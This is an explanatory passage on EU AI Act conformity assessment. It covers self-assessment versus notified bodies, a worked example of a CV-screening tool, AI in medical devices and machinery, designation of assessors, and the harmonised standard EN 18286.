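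4. **Access to the model.** If every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.
5. **Deciding.** The body issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data were inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
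6. **Auditing.** The body audits the quality management system periodically and may test certified AI systems again during these audits.

This examination is much more thorough than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which a company can withhold raw data and source code if the auditors decide they can manage without them. But Annex VII sets no interval for periodic audits, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies must visit the companies they certify at least once in most calendar years. A notified body can also look inside a model only after showing that documents, data and ordinary tests were not enough to assess the system.

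### Who must use which procedure

Only providers of biometric systems can be required to use a notified body. Under Article 43(1), they may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. They must use the Annex VII procedure if neither exists, or if they have applied the standards only in part.

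The same rule may eventually remove the need for a notified body to assess any stand-alone system. Once suitable standards are available, a company selling software that identifies faces in a crowd could follow them and assess itself.

For the other seven areas in Annex III, Article 43(2) requires internal control. A company that scores borrowers can hire an auditor for a second opinion, but it cannot replace its own assessment with the Annex VII procedure.

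If a biometric system will be used by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. Article 75(1e), added in 2026, also makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some third-party assessments. These include assessments of systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

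Suppose an AI laboratory uses its own language model to build a tool that infers customers' emotions from their voices. If the tool needs a third-party assessment, the laboratory applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. The laboratory still pays for the assessment, but the body has to satisfy the Commission to keep the work, which weakens its incentive to please the laboratory.

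### A CV-screening tool, from classification to sale

Suppose that the company from the earlier examples launches its applicant-ranking software in the EU in January 2028. Its first step is to classify the software, which falls under Annex III because it is intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. It does not help the company's case that a recruiter always makes the final choice. As Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, recruitment tools can be high-risk if they materially influence decisions, even when a person makes the final one.

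The company cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks because its software predicts from personal data how well each applicant would do the job, which is profiling. A separate tool that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify.

The company then works through the requirements and identifies bias against women as one of the risks. It decides to use its existing test with paired CVs, in which the software must shortlist the women's copies at least 90 per cent as often as the men's. It checks that its training data include people with career breaks and applicants from the countries where it plans to sell. To look for ethnic bias, it may need data on ethnic origin. The Act allows this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and if the company restricts access to the ethnicity data and deletes them afterwards.

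It also builds in logging, adds a button that lets recruiters override a ranking, and writes instructions that report accuracy for different groups of applicants. All of this goes into the technical documentation.

Because the software falls under employment, the company uses internal control. It goes through the three checks and finds that release 7, the version it plans to launch, shortlists the women's copies only 86 per cent as often as the men's. Under the company's ISO/IEC 42001 procedures, the head of product could approve an exception. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, so a manager cannot waive its requirements. The company fixes the problem, raising the figure to 93 per cent in the new version.

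The company could more easily have set the threshold at 80 per cent from the start. The Act requires thresholds to be appropriate to the system's purpose, and an authority might later object to this one, but under internal control nobody outside the company has to review it before launch.

A named person at the company then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act and that the company takes sole responsibility for the declaration. The company puts a digital CE marking in the software's interface, without an identification number because no notified body took part.

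Finally, before sales begin, the company registers itself and the software in the EU database. The public entry describes the software's purpose, the information it uses and its basic logic, and includes the declaration and the instructions. It does not include the technical documentation or test reports, which the company keeps for ten years in case the authorities ask for them.

Employers who buy the software must also follow its instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. An employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants may become a provider itself. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment.

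### What counts as a new system

A certificate under Annex VII is valid for at most four years for a stand-alone system and five for AI in a regulated product, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. The notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. A provider's own declaration under Annex VI has no expiry date. The provider must keep the declaration up to date, but may never have to repeat the assessment if the system does not change substantially.

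Under either procedure, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, as defined in Article 3(23). For example, if the applicant-ranking company started offering its software for choosing which employees to promote, it would have to assess the software again for that purpose.

Changes that the provider planned do not count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after launch, provided that the provider determined the changes at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain in that documentation how the system will continue to meet the requirements, and include the planned changes in the instructions for deployers.

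The company could use this approach for monthly retraining by writing in its file that it will retrain the same type of model on recent applications and release a new version only if women's copies do at least 90 per cent as well as men's. It could then release a version that scores 91 per cent without another assessment, but one that scores 88 per cent would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to fix it or keep the old one.

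This is a sensible way to regulate software that changes often, because it sets conditions for future versions instead of approving a single version. But it works only if the conditions are strict enough, and the company's software could fall from 97 to 90 per cent over a year while staying within the plan. Under internal control, the company writes the plan and nobody else approves it, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration reviews comparable plans for medical AI before a manufacturer can rely on them.

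The two procedures also differ in who decides whether an unplanned change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Under Annex VI, the provider decides, and it would have to spend time and money on a new assessment.

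### Monitoring and incident reports

After a system launches, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. Deployers may supply some of the data. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks and must follow a written plan.

The original Act told the Commission to set a binding template for that plan by February 2026. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. Lawmakers wanted to let providers tailor their monitoring to their organisations. But two companies selling similar software may measure different things at different intervals, which would make their results hard to compare.

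A provider that has reason to believe, for example from monitoring, that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty also covers data drift. If applicants' writing habits changed and the ranking software began to favour men, the company would have to act even though it had not modified the software. But Article 72 does not specify how often providers must monitor their systems.

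Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

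The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

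Unlawful discrimination by the ranking software would be a reportable incident because it breaches EU rules on fundamental rights, but it would be harder to recognise than a power cut. The company might see only a gradual decline in the share of women on shortlists. It would then have to work out whether the software, the employers or the mix of applicants caused the decline before it knew whether it had anything to report.

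Providers that use Annex VII have these same duties, and the notified body also audits them periodically. Under Annex VI, no outside body has to check the provider before or after launch. An authority may investigate if it has grounds for suspicion, but it has no duty to visit each provider.

### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be exempt from the requirements for some time. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in 2026 that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit before the date, it can keep selling others without an assessment as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design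 has not changed.

The applicant-ranking company could therefore avoid an assessment by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Two identical products could then be on sale at the same time, one with a CE marking under the Act and one without. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, the company also has a reason to put off improvements. The exemption may not last long for software that developers rework often, but a credit-scoring tool that a bank leaves unchanged could remain exempt indefinitely.

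### Should providers assess their own systems?

The best argument for self-assessment is practical. Notified bodies need staff who understand both machine learning and the fields where it is used, and they must be designated for particular kinds of AI. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the national arrangements were not ready. If every exam-marking, recruitment and credit-scoring system needed an outside certificate by December 2027, many providers would have to wait, including careful ones. Requiring outside approval could also delay fixes, because a company that found bias in its software might hesitate to correct it if the change required another assessment.

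Defenders can add that providers who assess their own systems still face scrutiny. The provider is legally responsible for its declaration, and market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and training data. They can obtain the source code too, if they need it to judge conformity and other checks have not been enough. When an authority finds that a system does not comply, it must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. EU law has also long let manufacturers of many ordinary products declare conformity themselves.

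That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act applies something close to the lightest procedure in EU product law to systems that it calls high-risk. Its requirements are also unusually open to interpretation, and the less precise a requirement is, the more the outcome depends on who applies it. The ranking company chooses the fairness test, sets the pass mark, runs the test and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, all while it is waiting to launch.

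Enforcement after the fact also works less well for many of these systems than for ordinary products. Someone whose heater catches fire can complain, but a woman ranked 300th by recruitment software does not know that it would have ranked a man with the same CV 40th. Authorities will receive few complaints about such harm, so they will depend heavily on monitoring by the provider, whose own judgement is in question.

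An outside assessor would not solve all of this, since the provider would be its client. But it would still be a meaningful check, because it can see the data, run its own tests and refuse a certificate, and it risks losing its reputation and designation if it approves a bad system.

Nobody can yet compare results, because the rules have not begun to apply. The shortage of assessors is a better reason to start with self-assessment than to keep it permanently. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For instance, the Commission could require an independent bias test for recruitment and credit-scoring systems, where the people harmed are least likely to find out, and leave the rest of the assessment to the provider.

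## The EU AI Act: AI inside medical devices, lifts and other regulated products

EU law has long required notified bodies to examine many products such as lifts and medical scanners before sale, so their manufacturers face more outside scrutiny than the provider of a CV-screening tool. The AI Act adds its requirements to the product's existing assessment so that manufacturers do not need a separate one for the AI. But legislators wrote most of the existing procedures to catch problems such as weak cables and faulty valves, before they expected the products to contain AI.

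### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it meets both conditions in Article 6(1):

- The AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Annex I has two parts. Section A now contains 11 laws on products such as toys, boats, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, whose manufacturers must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Section B covers cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Very little of the Act applies to these products, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each sector's own law instead. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, no AI Act assessment applies to AI in vehicles yet, and the Act sets no timetable for one.

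A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. In 2026 the European Union narrowed this definition by specifying that a part performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that has no safety role and serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation, performance or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

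In a lift, for example, AI that predicts where people are waiting and sends cars to busy floors only improves performance. AI that uses a camera to stop the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. A program that schedules maintenance is harder to classify. The manufacturer may market it as a way to save money, but if technicians inspect the brakes only when the program schedules it, a missed fault could kill someone. The manufacturer would then struggle to argue that a failure of the program endangers nobody.

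The 2026 amendment also narrowed the second condition. A product no longer meets it if the law requires a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. For instance, a baby monitor might need a notified body's assessment only because of the radio frequencies it uses, and that would not make its AI high-risk.

### Which products need an outside assessor

The second condition is hard to apply because each product law has its own assessment procedures, and many let the manufacturer choose between several. Jacobs and colleagues compiled what they describe as the first comprehensive overview, a table based on the laws in Section A that shows every procedure, or combination of procedures, a manufacturer may use for each product category.

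Every one of the eight standard EU modules turned out to be available for some product. Besides modules A and H1, the important ones are these:

- **B:** a notified body examines the product's design, usually with a specimen. The manufacturer must combine this with another module that covers production.
- **C:** the manufacturer checks that its products match the approved design. In the variant C2, someone else also supervises checks at random intervals.
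- **D and E:** a notified body audits quality assurance, for production under D and for final inspection and testing under E.
- **F and G:** a notified body verifies the products themselves, against an approved design under F and as individual units under G.
- **H:** a notified body audits quality assurance for design, production and testing, but does not separately examine the design as it would under H1.

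Medical devices have procedures of their own, in the annexes to the Medical Devices Regulation. A selection from the table shows how much the options differ:

| Product | Procedures available | Does the product law require quality audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Toys that follow harmonised standards | A | No, and no notified body takes part |
| Other toys | B with C | No |
| Safety components for lifts | B with C2 or E, or H alone | Only with E or H |
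| Cableway components | B with D or F, or G or H1 alone | Only with D or H1 |
| Gas appliances made in series | B with C2, D, E or F | Only with D or E |
| Protective equipment in the highest risk category | B with C2 or D | Only with D |
| Class III medical devices | Annex IX, or Annex X with XI | Fully with Annex IX; otherwise for production at most |
| Custom-made medical devices, except class III implants | Annex XIII | No, and no notified body takes part |

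Jacobs and colleagues consider the lack of audits a serious weakness, because a one-time inspection cannot show how a manufacturer will handle an AI system whose behaviour changes later. Module H1 and the AI Act's own third-party procedure cover this, but few of the laws in Section A offer H1. Modules D and E help only a little, because mistakes in AI usually arise in choosing data and training the model, not in copying the finished software.

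### Risky products that the Act does not call high-risk

Because the AI Act takes its risk classification from product law, it also inherits that law's gaps. The manufacturer of a small boat for calm waters may assess the boat without a third party. If the manufacturer adds an AI system that steers around swimmers, the boat still needs no third-party assessment, so the AI is not high-risk under the Act, even though its purpose is plainly safety. Jacobs and colleagues object that the Act does not account for how much AI can add to a product's risk, although its preamble acknowledges that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

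Some product laws partly make up for this. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if machine learning performs the safety functions. The Medical Devices Regulation has similar provisions, but most of the other laws have none.

Jacobs and colleagues worry most about a gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices, which are made to a doctor's written prescription for one patient. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, these devices don't need assessment by a notified body, except for implants in class III, the highest risk class. The high-risk rules therefore don't cover the AI in the exempt devices, however dangerous a failure would be.

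Suppose a company writes a program to calculate one patient's chemotherapy doses, following the design in an oncologist's prescription. An error could kill the patient, so the program would belong in class III. But because it is made for one patient and is not an implant, the company needs no notified body, and so it does not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, testing or human oversight. It would have to meet all of them if it sold a standard program to hospitals.

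The gap is probably small now, because a product made for many patients does not become custom-made when a hospital adjusts it for one of them. It could grow if AI makes it cheap to design software for individuals. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators overlooked the problem and call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 amendment did not make.

It did help to settle another question they raised. Suppose a manufacturer of ride-on toy cars adds AI that brakes before an obstacle. If the manufacturer follows harmonised standards for toys, it may assess its own car. On a literal reading of Article 6(1), the braking system is then not high-risk, because the law does not require a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading. Article 43(3) allows this kind of self-assessment only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards covering the AI Act's requirements,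 and that condition would be pointless if the AI in self-assessed products were never high-risk.

The amended Article 43(3) supports their view. Under it, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure merely because a product contains a high-risk AI system. This makes sense only if a product can contain high-risk AI and still qualify for self-assessment. The toy manufacturer must therefore meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can assess its own compliance if it follows standards (or the Commission's common specifications) that cover all those requirements.

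### Three versions of Article 43(3)

Article 43(3) determines what the AI Act adds to a product's existing assessment. It has gone through three versions: the original of 2024, which the European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces, the Commission's proposal of November 2025, available from the Council of the European Union, and the text that lawmakers adopted in July 2026. All three keep the product law's procedure and add the AI Act's requirements for the system. They differ in which parts of the Act's third-party procedure, Annex VII, come with it:

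| What the assessment must include | Original, 2024 | Proposal, 2025 | Adopted text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the quality management system | Only if the product law requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing that system periodically | Only if the product law requires it | Implied by a general reference to Annex VII | Yes |
| Annex VII's rules on examining documentation, data and the model, and on further tests | Yes | No | Yes |

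Under the original text, a notified body could approve a product under modules B and C without assessing the manufacturer's quality management for its AI. The Commission tried to correct this by adding that assessment, but its proposal also deleted the rules on examining documentation and data. As a result, under module H, where the product law relies on quality assurance alone, a notified body could have approved the manufacturer's quality management without testing the AI.

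BSI (2026), also a notified body, objected to the same deletion. It warned that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test the data, so biases and gaps could go unnoticed. BSI earns money from such reviews, but its point is sound, because a well-managed company can still train its system on data from the wrong patients.

Jacobs and colleagues finished their article before lawmakers adopted the final text, so they criticise only the two earlier versions. The final text addresses both their criticisms of the procedure. It requires assessment and later audits of the quality management system, and it restores the rules on documentation, data, tests and access to the model. The manufacturer's choice of module now matters less, because it can no longer avoid an audit by choosing modules B and C, or an examination of the AI by choosing module H.

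Their criticisms of the risk classification remain, because Article 43(3) applies only to systems that are already high-risk and so does not protect the patient with the custom-made dosing program. The new text is also unclear about who assesses quality management when manufacturers assess themselves. It requires an assessment under parts of Annex VII that assume a notified body, yet it allows the toy manufacturer to do without one. Presumably the manufacturer would check its own quality management, as it would under internal control.

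The Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties for products whose own laws already give equal or better protection. It must specify which duties it will limit by 2 August 2027, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. For example, medical device manufacturers already have to manage risks under medical device law, so repeating that work may add little. Limiting the AI Act's rules on biased training data would be harder to justify unless medical device law contained an equivalent.

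### Diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulation

Suppose a company sells software that reads brain scans in emergency departments, flags signs of bleeding and moves those patients up the queue. The software is itself a medical device, so it doesn't matter whether it is also a safety component. A missed bleed could lead to death, which puts the software in class III. Devices in that class must be assessed by a notified body, so the software meets both conditions of Article 6(1).

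OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that medical device law first determines a device's class, and that most AI devices that need a notified body then become high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act does not change the class. Most devices in class I, the lowest, need no notified body, so their AI is usually not high-risk.

Software that sorts emergency patients also appears in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. If it were not a medical device, the company could assess it without an outside body. Because it is one, Article 43(3) requires the company to follow the medical device procedure, which is stricter here.

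The company chooses Annex IX of the Medical Devices Regulation, under which the notified body examines its quality management and technical documentation. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group of medical device regulators and the EU's AI Board, the same notified body can assess the device under the Regulation and the AI Act together. The company adds the AI Act's procedures to its existing quality management system and keeps all the device's documentation in one technical file.

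The notified body checks the clinical evidence, as it would for any device in this class. It also examines the training data and finds that nearly all the scans came from new machines in three university hospitals. It asks for separate results for scans from older machines. The software misses 4 per cent of bleeds on scans from the new machines and 11 per cent on scans from the older ones, which many smaller hospitals still use.

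The company's stated overall miss rate of 5 per cent was true of its own test data, but those data do not represent the hospitals where it plans to sell. The instructions would mislead doctors there, and the company's quality management failed to catch the problem. The notified body could question the application on any of these grounds, and it refuses the certificate because of the data.

Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, the notified body would still have examined the device's documentation, because medical device law requires this for class III devices. But it would have lost the AI Act's explicit right to access the training data, and a summary in the documentation might have shown only the 5 per cent.

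Suppose the company retrains the software on scans from older machines, gets its certificate and releases an improved version a year later. It then has to consider both laws again. Under medical law, the notified body must approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Describing the change in advance can spare the company a new assessment under the AI Act, but the medical rules still apply. The notified body also audits the company periodically, so it can check whether monitoring in hospitals would reveal a rising miss rate, for instance after a hospital replaces its scanners.

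The CE marking does not protect the company if the software injures someone. Jacobs and colleagues advise providers to consider the gaps in an assessment procedure when they estimate their liability, because a product can pass the assessment without meeting the safety requirements.

### Why machinery has its own regime

Industry groups argued that manufacturers should not have to follow a general AI law alongside the law for their product. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) warned that following both laws in sectors such as machinery, cars and medicine could duplicate documentation, strain notified bodies and lead to conflicting technical approaches. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, also called for "sectoral integration".

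Lawmakers accepted the argument for machinery. They moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, citing its overlaps with the AI Act and the sector's specific nature. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

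The aim is a similar level of protection under one law instead of two. BSI had opposed moving any product laws out of Section A. It argued that this would reduce the role of harmonised standards and notified bodies, make protection depend on later decisions by the Commission, and fragment the rules.

The change may also reopen the gap that lawmakers had just closed in Article 43(3), which no longer applies to machinery. A manufacturer of machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning still needs a notified body, but it can choose modules B and C, which include no audit of quality management. The Commission's new power covers health and safety requirements, not the choice of modules. The Commission can require a robot arm manufacturer to have a quality management system for its AI, but whether it can make a notified body audit that system is unclear.

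Medical devices stayed in Section A, which disappointed some manufacturers and their advisers. The Commission had separately planned to assess AI devices entirely under medical law and, according to Medical Device Network, expected this to reduce paperwork. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) describes stakeholders as divided, with some welcoming a simpler system and others fearing that the plan would transfer gaps from one law to another. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks keeping devices in Section A makes no difference to the requirements, because lawmakers would otherwise have copied them into medical law. The decision does affect who may carry out the assessments, since notified bodies for medical devices may now need a new designation under the AI Act.

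### Who will do the assessments

A notified body can assess an AI system only after a member state has designated the body for that kind of system. Annex XIV, which the European Union added in 2026, lists the codes that define the scope of each designation. Eleven codes cover AI under the product laws in Section A, three cover biometric systems, and eight describe the type of technology, such as AI that processes text, AI that processes images and video, or generative AI.

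To assess the brain-scan software, a notified body would need designation under the codes for medical devices and for images and video. If the company added a language model that wrote reports for doctors, the body would also need the code for generative AI. Agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue tasks with some independence, has no specific code, so it falls under the last one, for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". Designation under that code would therefore be weak evidence that a body knew how to test an agent that ordered further scans by itself. The Commission can add more specific codes later.

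Jacobs and colleagues consider the accreditation standards for assessors mostly suitable. Where a product law uses the standard for management auditors, accreditation bodies also require knowledge of the product. People who know AI are harder to find. In RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, a report from a conference on medical regulation, one speaker said that "everyone is struggling to get talent" in data science and machine learning. Notified bodies compete with other companies for these specialists, and the speaker expected costs to rise.

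There is no official count of bodies designated under the AI Act, and there may be few or none. HealthAI reports that member states had designated 51 bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation by October 2025, but those designations do not automatically extend to the AI Act. BSI points out that authorities tested these bodies' competence to assess medical devices, not AI. It wants the bodies to prove only the additional skills needed to assess AI, instead of applying from the beginning.

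Lawmakers partly did this. A body can reuse its existing documents, and if it is designated under several product laws, it needs to apply only once under the AI Act. It can also combine its applications under the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for a joint procedure. BSI noted that the Medical Devices Regulation does not provide for one.

Existing notified bodies may assess AI before they have the new designation if authorities have already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. The law's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end at about the same time, but the article itself sets only the deadline for applying. If the preamble is right, a body that applied in January 2028 and was still waiting for a decision could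 not assess AI in the six months before the rules for products begin to apply in August 2028. BSI had already criticised the proposal for not explaining what bodies could do during the 18 months.

Notified bodies had raised the capacity problem well before this. In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). Team-NB (2025) also told the Commission that frequent rule changes made assessments more expensive because companies were unevenly prepared.

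In 2026 Team-NB warned that designation could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB thought this was unlikely to succeed, and noted that legislators had postponed the rules by one year after leaving almost two years largely unused. Its members would benefit from an easier designation process, but their concern about the timetable is reasonable because a manufacturer cannot complete its assessment until a body has been designated to carry it out.

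The same assessors will also have to meet new demands under medical device law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines, which exempt only contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Notified bodies doubt they have enough staff to comply. They would have to work faster on ordinary medical devices while training people to assess AI, and both could delay a manufacturer that applied in early 2028.

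## EN 18286 and the European standards behind the AI Act

The AI Act leaves terms such as "appropriate" accuracy for harmonised standards to make more precise. So far the Commission has cited only one such standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system and sets no level for accuracy or data.

### The committee and its programme

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, CENELEC for electrical technology and CEN for most other fields. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with an updated one, M/613.

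In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. When a draft is ready, anyone may comment on it during the enquiry stage. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. Next, the Commission checks, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard.

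The main standards in the programme appear in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft:

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026; not cited |
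| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Not cited |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10, in support of prEN 18284 | Not cited |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Not cited |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Not cited |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Not cited |

JTC 21 is also working on standards for conformity assessment, for event logs, and for testing systems that process language or images.

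The programme is late partly because JTC 21 began work while the law was still changing. JTC 21 also could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, because the Commission had judged it unsuitable. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, they allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote and publish a draft directly after a favourable enquiry vote. EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote anyway, since the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

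### From regulatory strategy to product design

The enquiry draft sets out the provider's duties in clauses 4 to 10, some of which have different numbers in the published standard.

Under clause 4, the provider identifies the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and writes a strategy for meeting them. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, it can follow a cited harmonised standard, a common specification from the Commission, another standard or its own solution. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

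Every provider is in that position for now, because the Commission has cited no standards for the system itself. The applicant-ranking company would have to justify its paired-CV test and its 90 per cent threshold.

Clauses 5 to 7 cover management, objectives, staff and communication, and resemble the corresponding parts of ISO/IEC 42001. They add a requirement that the provider make a specific role responsible for approving measures against risk. The provider also needs a process for informing authorities, notified bodies and deployers when a system does not comply.

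Clause 8 covers the AI system's life cycle. The provider divides the cycle into stages and translates the law into requirements that engineers can design for and verify. "The software must be fair" would not qualify because nobody could check it, but the company's 90 per cent rule would. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. The provider has to choose those limits, as it does under the Act.

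The provider must also validate every modification before release, even one too small to require a new conformity assessment. The ranking company's untested release 6.1 would probably break this rule, but under ISO/IEC 42001 it broke only the company's own promise.

Clause 9 requires the provider to control bought-in components, data and services through its quality management system and to re-evaluate its suppliers. If the ranking company built its software on another firm's language model, it would need a way to check that model when the supplier updated it. But the draft only recommends that the provider tell suppliers what it needs, and a small company may have little influence over a large AI laboratory.

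### Modifications, continuous learning and monitoring

EN 18286 has to cover systems that change after launch. The draft requires the provider to review both planned and unintended changes, and to keep each system under "recurrent review" to detect changes in risk. If a change creates a risk that the provider had not accepted at the last conformity assessment, the provider must act where necessary.

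A provider whose system keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance, as the Act allows. The draft suggests what the description could contain:

- the changes themselves and their expected effect on performance;
- a way to tell the versions apart, so that an authority does not compare one version with another's documentation;
- a step-by-step procedure for each update, including the data, the tests and the limits for accepting the results;
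- an assessment of the risks, including the cumulative effect of all the changes.

The Act's rule on planned changes would let the ranking company's software decline slowly while staying within the plan. The cumulative assessment addresses this weakness, because a company that assessed the changes together would have to consider the decline before it began. However, the draft says only that the documentation "can include" these items, so a provider could follow the standard and leave the cumulative assessment out.

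The rules on post-market monitoring are firmer. The provider must monitor the system from when it goes on sale until nobody uses it any more. Monitoring must be "active and systematic", so waiting for complaints is not enough, and it must include feedback from the people affected. If only the deployer can see how the system performs, the provider must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions where needed to reduce risk.

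The provider also has to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft mentions single events, several events within a period, gradual shifts in performance and tolerances around a threshold. Suppose the ranking company repeats its test each month with fresh CVs, and the women's copies do 97 per cent as well as the men's in January, 95 per cent in February and 93 per cent in March. A rule triggered only by results below 90 per cent would not flag this decline, but one triggered by a fall of more than three points within three months would flag it in March. The company would then have to correct the problem, look for its cause and check whether its other products shared it.

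This is close to adaptive scoring, except that the company writes the rules, runs the tests and does not have to publish the results. EN 18286 also does not set a minimum frequency for the tests, so another company could follow the standard and test once a year.

### What the citation covers

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on Ingenieros.es.

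Annex ZA of EN 18286, which links the standard's clauses to the AI Act, covers Article 17(1), on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to write the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It does not cover the later rules in Article 11 on what the documentation must show. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," but Annex ZA supports a more modest claim.

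EN 18286 also does not fully cover Article 17(1), which requires the quality management system to include risk management under Article 9. The draft's Annex ZA covers this point only if the provider already has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, which EN 18286 cannot establish. A provider can therefore follow the whole standard and still have to prove separately that its AI system meets the requirements for risk management, data and accuracy. The European Commission's 2025 request ties the presumption of conformity for those requirements to standards covering Articles 9 to 15.

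Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15. Neither exists yet, so under the present rules a company selling face-recognition software would have to use an outside assessor, even if it followed EN 18286 perfectly. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not then planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

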